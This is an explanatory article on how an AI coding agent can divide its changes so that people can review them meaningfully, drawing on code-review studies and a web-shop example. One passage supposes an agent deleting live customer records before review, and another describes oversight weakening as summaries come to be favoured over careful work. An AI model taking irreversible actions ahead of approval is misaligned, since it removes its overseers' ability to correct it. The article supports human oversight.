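# How an AI Agent Should Divide Its Work So That People Can Review It

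## What makes a person's review of an agent's work meaningful

In human review of an AI agent's work, a person accepts, rejects or changes what the agent has done or proposes to do. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a user and carries it out over many steps that it chooses itself, using tools such as a code editor, a browser or email. On a coding task, it might search files, edit them, run programs, read the error messages and try again, and it may change thousands of lines before anyone looks. The reviewer may be the person who set the task or a colleague who had never heard of it.

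Most of what researchers know about such reviews comes from software, where people were checking one another's changes long before agents wrote any. The reviewer usually sees a diff, which shows the lines that a change adds and removes. Altering one word shows up as one line removed and one line added. A commit is one recorded step in a project's history, which people can inspect or undo by itself. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to a shared project, and somebody normally reviews it before the project accepts, or "merges", it. Most projects also run automated tests, small programs that check whether the code still gives the expected results. An approval prompt comes earlier, when the agent stops during its work to ask whether it may run a certain command or send a certain email, and waits for a yes or a no.

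Pull requests and approval prompts both require a person to decide something. The unit of review is the portion of work that a reviewer considers in one such decision. An agent may take three hundred steps, such as opening a file or rerunning a test, without anyone having to decide on each one. A task is what the user asked for, and the agent may return it as one unit or as ten. A message that requires no decision, such as a progress report, is not a unit. A request is one occasion on which the agent asks a person to decide. It can contain several units if the reviewer is free to accept some and refuse others, but it is a single unit if the reviewer must accept or refuse everything together, however many commits it includes.

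### A web shop changes its payment provider

Suppose the owner of a web shop tells an agent to move the shop to a new payment provider, and the agent returns one pull request with 1,400 changed lines.

| Part of the change | Lines | Share | What a person has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical renaming | 900 | 64.3% | Very little; a program can confirm that only names changed |
| Code for the new provider | 250 | 17.9% | Whether payments, refunds and failed payments work |
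| Tests | 200 | 14.3% | Whether they check the right things |
| Deletion of old customer records | 30 | 2.1% | Whether the shop may lose these records at all |
| Rounding of prices | 20 | 1.4% | Whether customers should pay the new totals |

The deletion and the rounding take up only 50 lines, under 4 per cent of the total, but they most need a person's judgement. A trial payment will expose many of the faults in the provider code. These 50 lines, however, run without error, and a test the agent wrote to match the new rounding will pass. Whether the shop has to keep the deleted records, or may charge a cent less, is a business question, and the answer may not be in the code.

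Experienced reviewers give some lines more attention than others, but the way they sort changes would not necessarily protect the shop. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 real reviews. The reviewers counted renaming and tests as easy and complex logic as hard. They also counted small changes to logic as easy, and the twenty lines about rounding look like a small change. In five of the reviews, the reviewer dealt with the easy material first, which in the shop's case could mean going through some 1,100 lines of renaming and tests before anything else. Line count is a poor guide too. The largest change in the study ran to 34,520 lines because it included a large generated file.

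### Four conditions

A reviewer who approves the 1,400 lines has meaningfully reviewed them only if a defect in them could have changed her decision. This requires that she can understand the unit, is in a position to notice a defect in it, has time to look, and can still change the outcome. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other three hold.

**Understanding.** To understand a unit, a reviewer must know both what it changes and why. Suppose she gets the 20 rounding lines by themselves, with a worked example in which three items each carry 33.5 cents of tax. The old code rounds each amount to 34 cents and charges 102 cents in all, while the new code adds first, gets 100.5 and charges 101. She can see the difference, she has the afternoon free, and nothing goes live without her approval. But nobody has told her whether the new provider requires this method or the agent just happened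 to write it that way, so she cannot tell whether the change is a defect or a requirement.

Reviewers report this kind of gap often. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at one large software company. Compared with the time before AI-assisted writing, 49 per cent said they more often meet authors who cannot explain or justify a change, while 26 per cent said they meet them less often. In a survey of 239 practitioners, Roy (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found that AI authorship by itself did not lead people to reject a pull request. The effort they expected to spend depended on whether the pull request had a bounded scope, a rationale grounded in the project, checks beyond the automated tests and a person who would answer for it afterwards. Roy uses the term "reviewability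 debt" for missing rationale, validation and ownership, which leave the reviewer to do work that the author did not do.

A change can be too large to understand even when its purpose is clear. One of the reviewers whom Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed read only part of a change because the whole was "impossible to fit" into the head. Another said that he trusted the passing tests when a pull request was really big. The study distinguishes full reviews from ones that focus on certain aspects, ones that cover only some sections, and shallow ones, in which the reviewer judges by outside signs such as test results. A reviewer can approve a change after any of these. Sometimes the author can make a change smaller and still fully achieve its purpose. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes a pull request to Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine, that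 arrived with more than 1,200 changed lines of code and tests. After several rounds, the project accepted a 191-line version in which the change in behaviour was easy to see.

**Noticing.** A reviewer can understand everything in front of her and still have no chance of catching the defect, because what would give it away is somewhere else. Take two lines from different files of the web shop:

```
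price = 1999            # checkout file: the price in cents
charge(euros = price)   # payment file: bills this many euros
```

Suppose one line of an agent's code stores a price in cents, and another passes that price to a billing function that takes euros. Both are common practices and neither line is wrong alone, but together they bill a customer 1,999 euros for an item that costs 19.99. This is a delocalised defect, one that a reader can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the work. If the agent sends the two lines to two reviewers as separate units, both reviewers will approve them, even if they read carefully, have as much time as they want and have full power to refuse.

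Reviewers miss some defects that are in the diff because nothing about them stands out. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The fault was easy to overlook, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. In a second case, the bug was in code next to the change, where a data type mismatch was silently wiping a store of encryption keys each time the system synchronised. Anthropic chose both cases to promote an automated reviewer, so they show that such defects occur but not how often. Passing tests offer little reassurance about such defects. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* gives the example of a missing permission check on a path through the program that no test takes. A developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues recalled an AI-written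 fix that solved its problem but would have damaged how nearly everyone views their mail, which the team noticed only after accepting the fix.

The reviewer also needs enough **time**. With the rounding lines, the worked example and a clear statement of which method the shop's accountant requires, she could spot the error in ten minutes. But she has only two minutes, because a release is waiting and eleven other pull requests are in her queue.

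In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 41 per cent of developers said they felt pressure to review faster at least about half the time, and 35 per cent said their reviews were less thorough than they wanted at least that often. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56 per cent and easier for 22 per cent. One interviewee said of authors in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only 9 per cent of the developers invited took part, and those under strain may have been more likely to answer, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. AI review tools did not obviously relieve the pressure. Most respondents thought the tools made their reviews faster and better, but those who used them had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because overloaded developers are more likely to use them.

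Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 per cent of the pull requests opened on GitHub, the code-hosting site, in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March. GitHub treats the figure as a minimum, since it can count only the agents it detects. The number of pull requests still waiting for a person is harder to find, but Lamb gives it for one project, DataFusion, which had about 300 open in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Not all of them came from agents, but Lamb attributes most of the new ones to short prompts with little or no human checking. One account opened twelve in under three hours. Writing a pull request now takes far less effort than reviewing it, and nothing in the process makes authors wait for reviewers to finish earlier pull requests before opening more.

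**The reviewer needs to be able to change the outcome.** Suppose she reads the 30 lines that delete customer records, immediately sees that the tax office requires the shop to keep those records, and has all day to respond. But the agent already ran the deletion against the live database that morning to test its code. She can reject the pull request to keep the code from being merged, but the shop can't recover the deleted records unless it has a backup.

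This condition is fairly lenient for code alone, since a team can usually undo a commit after merging it. It matters more when the agent acts on something outside the project's history, such as a database, a bank account or another person's inbox. An email, for example, has no diff and can't be undone once it is sent. The four conditions largely apply to such work too, but the figures above do not, because they describe software developers, who have better tools for inspecting and reversing changes than someone whose agent books travel or answers customers.

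### What oversight demands of the user

Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions may approve without looking, partly because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem starts with how demanding the role is. The user of an agent has her own goal and must also supervise the system that pursues it. At each decision, she has to assess the situation as an expert in the task would and anticipate unintended results. She also has to follow a multi-step plan, draw on scattered sources, and keep in mind the agent's goals, current state and past actions. They write that current interfaces do not support that load on memory. Rules for AI oversight list what an overseer must be able to do but seldom address whether anyone could do it at every decision.

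In the web shop, the owner may face all this in one approval prompt. The agent asks whether it may run a script with a dull name. To answer well, she has to know that the script deletes records, remember that half an hour earlier the agent classed those records as unused, and see that the classification was only a guess. These facts may all be available to her, but spread over a long log of the agent's reasoning, the tools it chose and the settings it passed to them. Mitchell and colleagues hold that checking outputs alone will not reliably catch agents' errors, but also that agents generate intermediate material faster than people can review it, so showing the reviewer more is not enough.

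Their larger claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when the machine fails. They add that if developers treat approvals as evidence of good work, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which in turn make careful review less likely.

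This position paper reports no experiment of its own, and its case for lasting decline relies on early studies, including one of brain activity during essay writing, and on users' accounts of their own boredom. A critic could reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a running plan. That answer is convincing about the demands of a single decision, but less so about what happens to reviewers over years, which nobody has yet had time to observe with agents.

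One of their remedies is for the agent to finish "a logical unit of work" and then present all of it as a diff, so that the user can judge related actions together. They do not say how large a unit can be before the reviewer can no longer take it in.

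## How the size of a change affects the defects reviewers find

Programmers have long followed a rule of thumb that a single review should cover 200 lines of code, or 400 at most. Shah (2026), in *Code Review Best Practices That Actually Scale*, lists 400 lines per pull request first among the limits a team should set. The online textbook *Modern Code Review* teaches "The 400-Line Rule". *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, a blog post about one software team, applies the lower figure to work done with AI. After the team adopted AI, its average pull request grew from 232 to 817 lines, and the post infers that reviewers now overlook more. An agent could follow such a rule simply by counting lines and stopping at 400, but whether that would help its reviewers depends on where the numbers come from.

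### The Cisco study

Smart Bear Software finished a study of code review at Cisco Systems in May 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers of MeetingPlace, Cisco's teleconferencing product, reviewed every change before it entered the shared code, for a total of 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear sold review software, and its founder, Jason Cohen, confirmed in an interview with Dr. Dobb's that the developers used it. The company's own summary, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published by AgileConnection, advises reviewers to take on at most 200 lines at once, with 400 as the "absolute maximum", to read no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

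Smart Bear scored each review by the number of defects found per thousand lines, and treated this score as a measure of how effective the review was. It reasoned that if two people review the same code and one finds more defects, that person did better. This is right, because both had the same defects to find. Smart Bear then divided by the number of lines in order to compare reviews of different code, and that only works if every thousand lines contain roughly the same number of defects. What a team wants to know is the detection rate, the share of the defects present that a reviewer finds. The two are related as follows:

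defects found per 1,000 lines = detection rate × defects present per 1,000 lines

Smart Bear knew how many defects reviewers found per thousand lines, but not how many defects the changes contained. Suppose a reviewer finds four defects in every change, whatever its length. Her rate per thousand lines is 40 for a change of 100 lines, 20 for 200 lines, 10 for 400 and 4 for 1,000. If each change contained exactly four defects, she missed none, and her rate fell by 90 per cent only because the changes were longer. If the longest change contained 40 defects, she missed 36 of them, but her rate is still 4. A graph of her rates would drop steeply over the first few hundred lines and then level off, which looks like a threshold even though the way she reads doesn't change at 200 lines or any other length.

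The reviewers at Cisco may have found defects at a steady rate and stopped after an hour or so, in which case they would have found about as many in a long change as in a short one. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blogger's critical reading of the full chapter on the study, reports that 94 per cent of reviews produced fewer than 20 defects an hour, whatever the size of the change. Smart Bear concluded that reviewers missed the remaining defects in long changes, which is plausible. But long changes may also have had fewer defects per line to begin with, since moved and renamed code makes a change longer without adding much that can go wrong. Nobody can tell these two explanations apart using the Cisco data.

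The limit on reading speed has the same problem. A review's score equals the defects found per hour divided by the thousands of lines read per hour, so anyone who finds defects at a constant hourly rate gets a lower score by reading faster. Smart Bear said to expect about 15 defects an hour and gave the average score as 32 defects per thousand lines. A reviewer who always finds 15 defects an hour will therefore score below average when reading faster than about 470 lines an hour (15 ÷ 0.032). Smart Bear reported below-average scores in 87 per cent of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour. So the speed limit may be little more than a by-product of how the company calculated the score. The one-hour limit, at least in the summary, combines the other two (400 lines at 400 lines an hour), though the summary adds that many other studies support it.

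The defect counts also come from only 300 of the 2,500 reviews. Smart Bear did not trust the defects logged in its database, so it picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects by reading the discussions. Reviewers had found no defects in 61 per cent of those reviews, which leaves fewer than 120 with any. The company counted any code change that would not have happened without the review as a defect, so a clearer variable name could count as much as a bug fix.

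In about 15 per cent of the study's reviews, the author had added notes for the reviewer beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes. Smart Bear's reasoning about long changes would imply that the notes made reviewers less effective. The company considered this, read through 300 such reviews, and decided that the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. It may well be right, but it therefore interpreted a low score as bad reviewing when the change was long and as good preparation when the author had left notes.

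As a second source for the rule, *Modern Code Review* cites a study of 212,687 pull requests from 82 open-source projects, which it says found that 66 to 75 per cent of all defects are detected in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. But the abstract of that study, *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale* by Mariotto, Adriano, Eichhorn and colleagues (2025), describes different work. Language models graded the quality of the pull requests on six software engineering competencies, and 38 professionals compared original and rewritten pull request descriptions. The abstract gives no defect counts and no limit on size. Even if the percentage is correct, it only shows where the detected defects were. Suppose reviewers detected 100 defects, 70 of them in mid-sized pull requests. Those pull requests might have contained 70 defects in total, or 700. The percentage may be high simply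 because most of the code arrived in pull requests of that size.

### An experiment with planted defects

To measure what share of defects reviewers find, researchers have to know how many there are, so they usually plant them. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) did this in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. They took three real changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor, and added defects that ranged from misspelled messages to a forgotten adjustment in a complex algorithm. Fifty people, 46 of them professional developers, reviewed all three changes in a browser. None had contributed to jEdit. The reviewers had no time limit and looked only for code that would behave wrongly, not for code that was hard to maintain. Everyone started with a change of 31 lines, then reviewed the two larger ones in random order.

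| | 31-line change | 233-line change | 490-line change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 12 | 83 | 57 |
| Defects present | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Defects found, on average | 1.76 | 3.50 | 3.16 |
| Detection rate | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Average time in minutes | 8.5 | 26.9 | 23.9 |
| Defects found per 1,000 lines | 57 | 15 | 6 |
| Lines read per hour | 220 | 520 | 1,230 |

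Cyclomatic complexity is the number of separate paths through a piece of code, so it rises with every "if". The last two rows are calculated by dividing figures from the other rows.

The fall from 59 to 35 per cent could just mean that the larger changes contained harder defects. Baum and colleagues therefore compared defects of a single kind, a function call with its arguments in the wrong order. In the small change, a function that moves a column expects the old position first, and the call passes the new position first:

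```
columnMoved(from, to)          # definition: old position, new position
columnMoved(newPos, oldPos)    # call: new position, old position
```

This is a delocalised defect, like the mix-up of cents and euros in the web shop. The 31-line change contained one such swap and the 490-line change contained two.

Twenty-five reviewers got the 490-line change straight after the small one. Of these, 19 found the swap in the small change, but only 9 found one of the two swaps in the large change and only 8 found the other. In the 19-to-9 comparison, 10 reviewers found only the swap in the small change, and nobody found only the one in the large change. The other 25 reviewers saw the 490-line change last, and their results were almost the same, with 19 finding the swap in the small change and 10 and 8 finding the two in the large one. All four differences between the small and large changes were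 statistically significant, with large effects.

The main weakness is that the small change always came first, so tiredness or boredom could explain part of the gap. The reviewers clearly did flag, spending an average of 30 minutes on the first larger change and 21 minutes on the second, and finding 3.7 defects in the first and 3.0 in the second. Yet they were about as likely to find the swaps when the 490-line change came last as when it came in the middle, and Baum and colleagues conclude that fatigue did not play a major role. This is good evidence that reviewers didn't wear out over the session, but weaker evidence that they didn't make an effort on the opening task and relax straight after it. On the other hand, the reviewers knew the code and the tool least when they read the small change, which should have made its defects harder to find.

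Ninety-two people submitted at least the small review, and those who then dropped out had done worse on it, on average, than those who stayed. The fifty in the results were probably better or more patient than most reviewers, so the rates for an ordinary team could be lower.

Reviewers may have missed more defects in the larger changes because they had too much to keep in mind. Baum and colleagues tested this explanation with a standard measure of working memory, in which people do sums while trying to remember a series of letters. Among the 45 reviewers who took the test, those with higher scores tended to find more delocalised defects, though the link was fairly weak (a rank correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match). Scores were unrelated to finding defects visible in one place. This difference makes sense because, to notice a swapped argument, a reviewer has to remember the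 definition while reading the call.

But if overloaded memory caused the drop between the small and large changes, people with low scores should have dropped further than people with high scores, and the researchers found no reliable sign of that. Reviewers may instead have put less effort into each line when they saw how much there was to read. Time spent was the strongest predictor of the number of defects found, with about one more defect for every extra 15 minutes. This is a correlation, though, and keen reviewers may both stay longer and read better. An agent should put the definition and the call close together if memory is the problem, but if the problem is effort, the reviewer may need a reason to keep going, or fewer lines that waste her time.

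The experiment differs from ordinary review in that the code was new to all fifty reviewers, they could not ask the author anything, and the defects were much denser than in most professional code. Someone who asks an agent to change a program she has never read is also new to the code, so in that respect the experiment may fit the review of agents' work better than it fits a team reviewing its own code. But she can ask the agent questions about the change.

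### Lines, files and complexity

Reviewers in this experiment found 35 per cent of the defects in each of the two larger changes, but their Cisco score was 15 defects per thousand lines on the 233-line change and only 6 on the 490-line one. The score alone would suggest that they reviewed the longer change less than half as well. Smart Bear's summary says that above 1,000 lines an hour "the reviewer isn't actually looking at the code at all", but these reviewers found the same share of defects in the longer change, at about 1,230 lines an hour, as in the shorter one, at 520.

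The likely reason is that the 490 lines were easier to read, because much of that code had only been moved. The 233-line change altered the logic of the editor's search function and was more complex. The effects of length and complexity may have roughly cancelled out. Baum and colleagues are surprised by the match and ask whether they were "just lucky" or whether detection stops falling once a change is large enough. They did not try to separate size from complexity, because the two usually rise together, so their result doesn't show which one lowered the detection rate. *Modern Code Review* concedes that line counts are a rough measure, and contrasts a 400-line, well-documented interface, which takes little effort to review, with a 50-line change to a parallel algorithm.

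Size can also be measured by the number of files changed, which matters because a reviewer has to remember what she learned in one file when she reads the next. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford at Microsoft, reported that the share of useful comments falls as the number of files rises, though the decrease became noticeable only at 20 or more changed files. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites another 2015 paper, by Bosu and colleagues, for the same general pattern.

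The Microsoft figure is weak evidence about missed defects, however. The developer who wrote the change decided which comments were useful, and only about 15 per cent of comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half were about maintainability. A reviewer could miss every bug in a change and still leave useful comments. Familiarity with the code also seems to matter a good deal. When reviewers were new to a part of the code, 33 per cent of their comments were useful, compared with 67 per cent by their third review of the same part. If an agent knows who will review its work, that reviewer's familiarity with the code might be a better guide than a file count.

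Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, tried to measure defects more directly. They collected 330,343 pull requests, each changing at least two files, from 182 projects, and followed each file to the next pull request that changed it. If that later pull request was a bug fix, they took it as a sign that the earlier review had missed something. Files from pull requests of around ten files were the least likely to appear next in a bug fix. For pull requests of exactly ten files, the figure was 35.1 per cent, compared with over 60 per cent for those of two or three files and over 59 per cent for those of 20 or more.

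The result is evidence against the assumption that a smaller pull request is always safer. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small ones may leave reviewers without enough context to judge the change. But it would be a mistake to tell agents to aim for ten files. The overall association between size and later fixes was weak (0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1). The study identifies bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "fail" in commit messages, and a bug fixed later may have been in the file long before the review it is attributed to. Some small pull requests are also hurried repairs to code that keeps breaking, which would raise their rate of later fixes however carefully anyone reviewed them.

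They also found that each additional file lowers the odds that any given file gets a comment by about 8.7 per cent, so ten more files would cut those odds by about 60 per cent. The arithmetic effect in the Cisco study also applies here, though less strongly, because a reviewer who writes three comments on every pull request will leave more files without one as the number of files grows. An experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues describe, gives better evidence that reviewers' attention runs out. Its 106 participants were 64 per cent more likely to detect a bug in the first file they reviewed than in the last, and they spent less time on the later files.

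### What is left of the limit

There is reasonably good evidence that reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in larger changes. It comes mainly from one experiment with one small change, but the gap was wide and appeared in all four comparisons of the same kind of defect. The evidence does not show a threshold at 200 or 400 lines. The Cisco score would fall as changes got longer even if reviewers missed nothing, and Baum and colleagues tested no sizes between 31 and 233 lines, so the drop they found could be gradual or sudden and could begin anywhere in that range.

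Their results also make it hard to treat 200 to 400 lines as a safe range. Reviewers missed about two thirds of the defects in the 233-line change. They did better on the 31-line change but still missed two in five. That change is close in size to the median change at Google, which is 24 lines according to *Modern Code Review*.

The exact number for the speed limit is no better supported, though giving a reviewer more time probably does help. It is reasonable to expect fewer useful comments once a change reaches twenty files, at least at Microsoft. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found that smaller pull requests were not accepted or merged any faster, although teams sometimes give speed as a reason for keeping them small.

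None of this shows that if a large change is cut into small pieces, reviewers will find defects in each piece at the same rate as in a change that was small from the start. Baum and colleagues compared different changes, and explicitly left open what happens when the work can only be made small by dividing it in an "unnatural" way. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes an experiment that did divide a single change.

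In the web shop, an agent that followed the 400-line rule would have to split its 900 renamed lines into three pull requests. This would give the owner three more decisions, none of which would need her judgement. At Smart Bear's rate of 400 lines an hour, she would spend two and a quarter hours on the renaming and seven and a half minutes on the 50 lines that delete customer records and change the rounding. A line limit would not make her slow down for those 50 lines, because they are far below any limit that anyone has proposed.

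The agent can make better use of the evidence by having a program confirm that only names changed in the 900 lines, and telling the owner what the program checked. She can then concentrate on the other 500. If she finds four defects in them, her rate is 2.9 defects per thousand lines with the renaming included and 8 without it, although the defects are the same. The benefit is the two and a quarter hours she saves, which she can spend on the payment code or on asking her accountant about the records. The program has to check all 900 lines, because she will no longer be reading them and won't see if the agent changed a price along with a name.

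## Where to divide a change: single purpose and dependence

After a program has checked the 900 renamed lines, the owner of the web shop still has 500 lines to read, and approving them all together would decide several unrelated matters. She might want the new payment provider without the new rounding, or both but with her old customer records kept. Her agent has sent her a tangled change, one that mixes edits made for different purposes.

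A change can be tangled at any size. The 900 renamed lines have one purpose, while a twenty-line change could alter the rounding, correct a misspelled label and keep customers logged in for longer. According to KernelNewbies, a site for new contributors to the Linux operating system, renaming a function can touch 20 files and still go in as one change. *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review* (Tao and Kim, 2015) describes how six changed lines in one file of a chart-drawing library fixed a bug, removed an optional keyword and adjusted some formatting.

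Tao and Kim read 453 changes from four open-source projects and judged 17 per cent of them to be tangled, with individual projects ranging from 8 to 29 per cent. These changes predate coding agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compares pull requests from agents and from people, and finds that they differ most clearly in how the work is spread over commits and files. They differ fairly little in the number of lines, so a limit on lines would miss much of what sets agents' work apart.

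The Linux kernel documentation's *Posting patches* asks contributors not to mix types of change, because a critical security fix may get lost if it arrives together with rearranged and reformatted code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) goes further and states that tangled pull requests "significantly impede defect detection", but the most direct experiment on this claim does not support it.

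### One pull request or two

For *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase and colleagues recruited 28 people, 12 of them professional developers and the rest master's or PhD students. Each participant first built three small features in JPacman, a Java imitation of an arcade game, to get to know the code. They then reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files, where the researchers had planted three defects. Some of the lines gave one of the game's enemies a new way to choose its moves, and the others moved a method that all the enemies used into a shared parent class. Fourteen reviewers received both changes in one pull request, and the other fourteen received a separate pull request for each. The researchers assigned people at random, after balancing the groups for experience and knowledge of the game, and set no time limit.

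| | One pull request | Two pull requests | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defects found, out of 42 possible | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time in minutes | 14.2 | 13.4 | 0.66 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if splitting made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the fall in false alarms is statistically significant.

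Splitting did not help these reviewers find defects, but 28 people are too few to show that it never would. The published averages and spreads give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of splitting that runs from about 0.8 fewer defects found per reviewer to about 0.4 more. Reviewers of the single pull request found 1.4 defects on average, so a gain of 0.4 would be worthwhile, and an experiment this small could easily miss it. Only one person found the third defect, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the other two. The change was also fairly small, and di Biase and colleagues accept that tangling might do more harm in a larger change or for someone who reviews all day.

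The result on false alarms is fragile too. If one more reviewer in the split group had raised a false alarm, p would have risen to about 0.1. The researchers ran several such tests and chose not to correct for multiple comparisons. One researcher also manually classified each comment that didn't identify a planted defect as either a false alarm or a suggested improvement, so both of those rows depend partly on that person's judgement.

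The drop has a plausible explanation, though. One false alarm came from a reviewer who objected that only one class used a method, when other classes in the same family also used it. A reviewer would discover those other uses by opening related files, which people with two pull requests did more often in the screen recordings. They may have had more attention to spare for this because each pull request had a single subject.

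Tao and Kim had reported a more favourable result four years earlier. Eighteen students answered questions about twelve real tangled changes. They saw six in the usual way, file by file, and six with the edits grouped by purpose. Their answers scored 9.40 on average with the grouping and 7.94 without it (p = 0.01). They took 41 minutes with the grouping and 36 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Because every student worked both ways, differences in reviewing skill mattered less than in the JPacman experiment.

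However, most of the questions were about what a change did, such as which issues it addressed or which edits broke a pattern, and grouping the edits by purpose reveals part of the answer. The study did not count defects. It also used only changes that Tao and Kim's software had divided in the same way as human judges, so the result applies to changes that are divided well. Tao and Kim proposed a further experiment on changes cut into too many pieces, which could well confuse a reviewer. Splitting made no difference to how well the JPacman reviewers answered questions about the purpose of what they had read, but both groups could answer those questions correctly.

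The two experiments make it fairly likely that good division helps a reviewer understand a change, but they provide no evidence that it helps her catch more defects. A better argument for separating purposes, which holds even if she finds every defect, is that people can then accept or undo each change separately. If the rounding and the provider code are in one pull request, she can't accept one without the other. If they share a commit, anyone who later undoes the rounding also undoes the new provider.

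Developers themselves give this reason. For *What Makes a Code Change Easier to Review* (2018), Ram, Sawant and colleagues collected ten possible factors from 43 papers, blogs and guidelines, interviewed ten developers while they looked at real changes, and gathered ratings of 98 changes from 35 people who had just reviewed them. All ten interviewees objected to a change that addresses several issues. One, however, explained that such a change is harder to undo, and only then conceded that splitting it can also make it easier to review.

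Three other factors mattered more to the developers: a description that explains the change and the reason for it, a small size, and a clean commit history. Nine of the ten interviewees wanted to know why the author had made the change. The tenth preferred to trust the code, since "the code cannot lie and users do lie". One small change with no description was rated one star out of five. The interviewees also disliked histories full of commits called "fix this" and "fix that", which an agent would produce if it committed every attempt and correction. Most preferred one finished commit, unless each of several commits made sense alone.

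The study measured how easy people found a review, not how many defects they missed, but it suggests that an agent can't make up for a missing explanation by cutting its work into smaller pieces. Each piece needs its own explanation, so more pieces give the reviewer more text to read.

### Parts that depend on each other

Edits with different purposes may depend on each other. With the new rounding, the shop charges 101 cents of tax on the earlier order of three items. If the agent's refund code still rounds item by item, a customer who returns the items one at a time gets back 34 cents of tax each time. That adds up to 102 cents, one more than the shop charged.

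This is a delocalised defect, and putting the rounding and the refunds into separate pull requests would hide it. In the JPacman experiment, the reviewers with two pull requests did look up related files, but they read both pull requests within about 15 minutes. The shop owner might read the refund code a week after the rounding code, or leave it to a colleague who never saw the rounding code.

A badly placed cut can also stop the program from starting. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, give an example of two edits that fail separately in either order. In the shop, they could look like this:

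```
PROVIDERS = {"oldpay": OldPay}   # edit 1: replace with {"newpay": NewPay}
DEFAULT = "oldpay"               # edit 2: replace with "newpay"
provider = PROVIDERS[DEFAULT]    # looks up the provider when the shop starts
```

The two edits have to go into the same commit because the shop crashes if only one of them is made. After edit 1 alone, it looks for "oldpay" in a list that contains only "newpay", and after edit 2 alone, it looks for "newpay" in a list that contains only "oldpay".

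The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* requires the system to build and run after every patch (proposed change) in a series. One reason is git bisect, a tool that searches a project's history for the commit that introduced a fault. It tests a version from the middle of the history, keeps the half that must contain the fault, and repeats this until one commit remains, which takes three tests for eight commits. If the middle version doesn't start, the test can't show which half contains the fault.

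To see how often splitting breaks this requirement, Jiang and colleagues took 131 large changes that an agent had made to Python projects and divided each in several ways. When they gave each file its own commit, 27.5 per cent of the resulting histories contained at least one version that would not load. When they gave each block of changed lines its own commit, 37.4 per cent did. Two existing tools that group edits by purpose did only somewhat better, at 20.6 and 26.2 per cent, so dividing by purpose is not enough to ensure that every version loads.

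Jiang and colleagues' method loads the program's tests after each proposed commit. If they fail to load, the method reorders or regroups the edits, and as a last resort it merges neighbouring commits. Every version in all 131 histories was then runnable, and the median change still had eight commits. Keeping the program runnable therefore rarely forces an agent to deliver all its work in a single commit.

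The benefit to reviewers is less clear. Jiang and colleagues gave the divided histories to other agents that had to repair faults, along with the commit that git bisect had picked out. Four of six AI models repaired more faults with this help than without it, one repaired as many, and one repaired slightly fewer. In one case, the message on a faulty commit described some necessary line breaks as "redundant", and an agent that had already found the right repair kept reconsidering it until it ran out of steps. The researchers did not test whether people benefit from such histories.

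Their check also requires only that the tests load, not that they pass. It would miss the refund defect whatever order the steps came in, because both ways of rounding run without error. An agent can detect some dependences by running the program after each step, but it has to find others by working out what the numbers mean.

An agent that is still writing the code can rewrite the edits themselves, which a tool for splitting finished changes cannot do. It can first add "newpay" to the list beside "oldpay", then change the default, and remove "oldpay" some months later. The shop starts after each step. Keeping "oldpay" for those months is also safer for customers, since someone who paid through the old provider last week may still need a refund through it.

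A change can be divided into too many steps, even when each one runs. The Linux kernel documentation that forbids mixed patches also describes a developer who became unpopular after posting his edits to a single file as 500 separate patches.

### The order of the parts

Review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers simply start at the top. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, examined 292 review sessions at one company and found that 53 per cent began with the first file on the list. They also gave twelve developers the printed pieces of a change to sort into the best reading order, and surveyed 201 reviewers. From the answers they derived six principles:

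1. Put related parts as close together as possible.
2. Give information before the reader needs it.
3. Where these two principles conflict, keep related parts together.
4. Treat closely related parts as one block when placing them among the rest.
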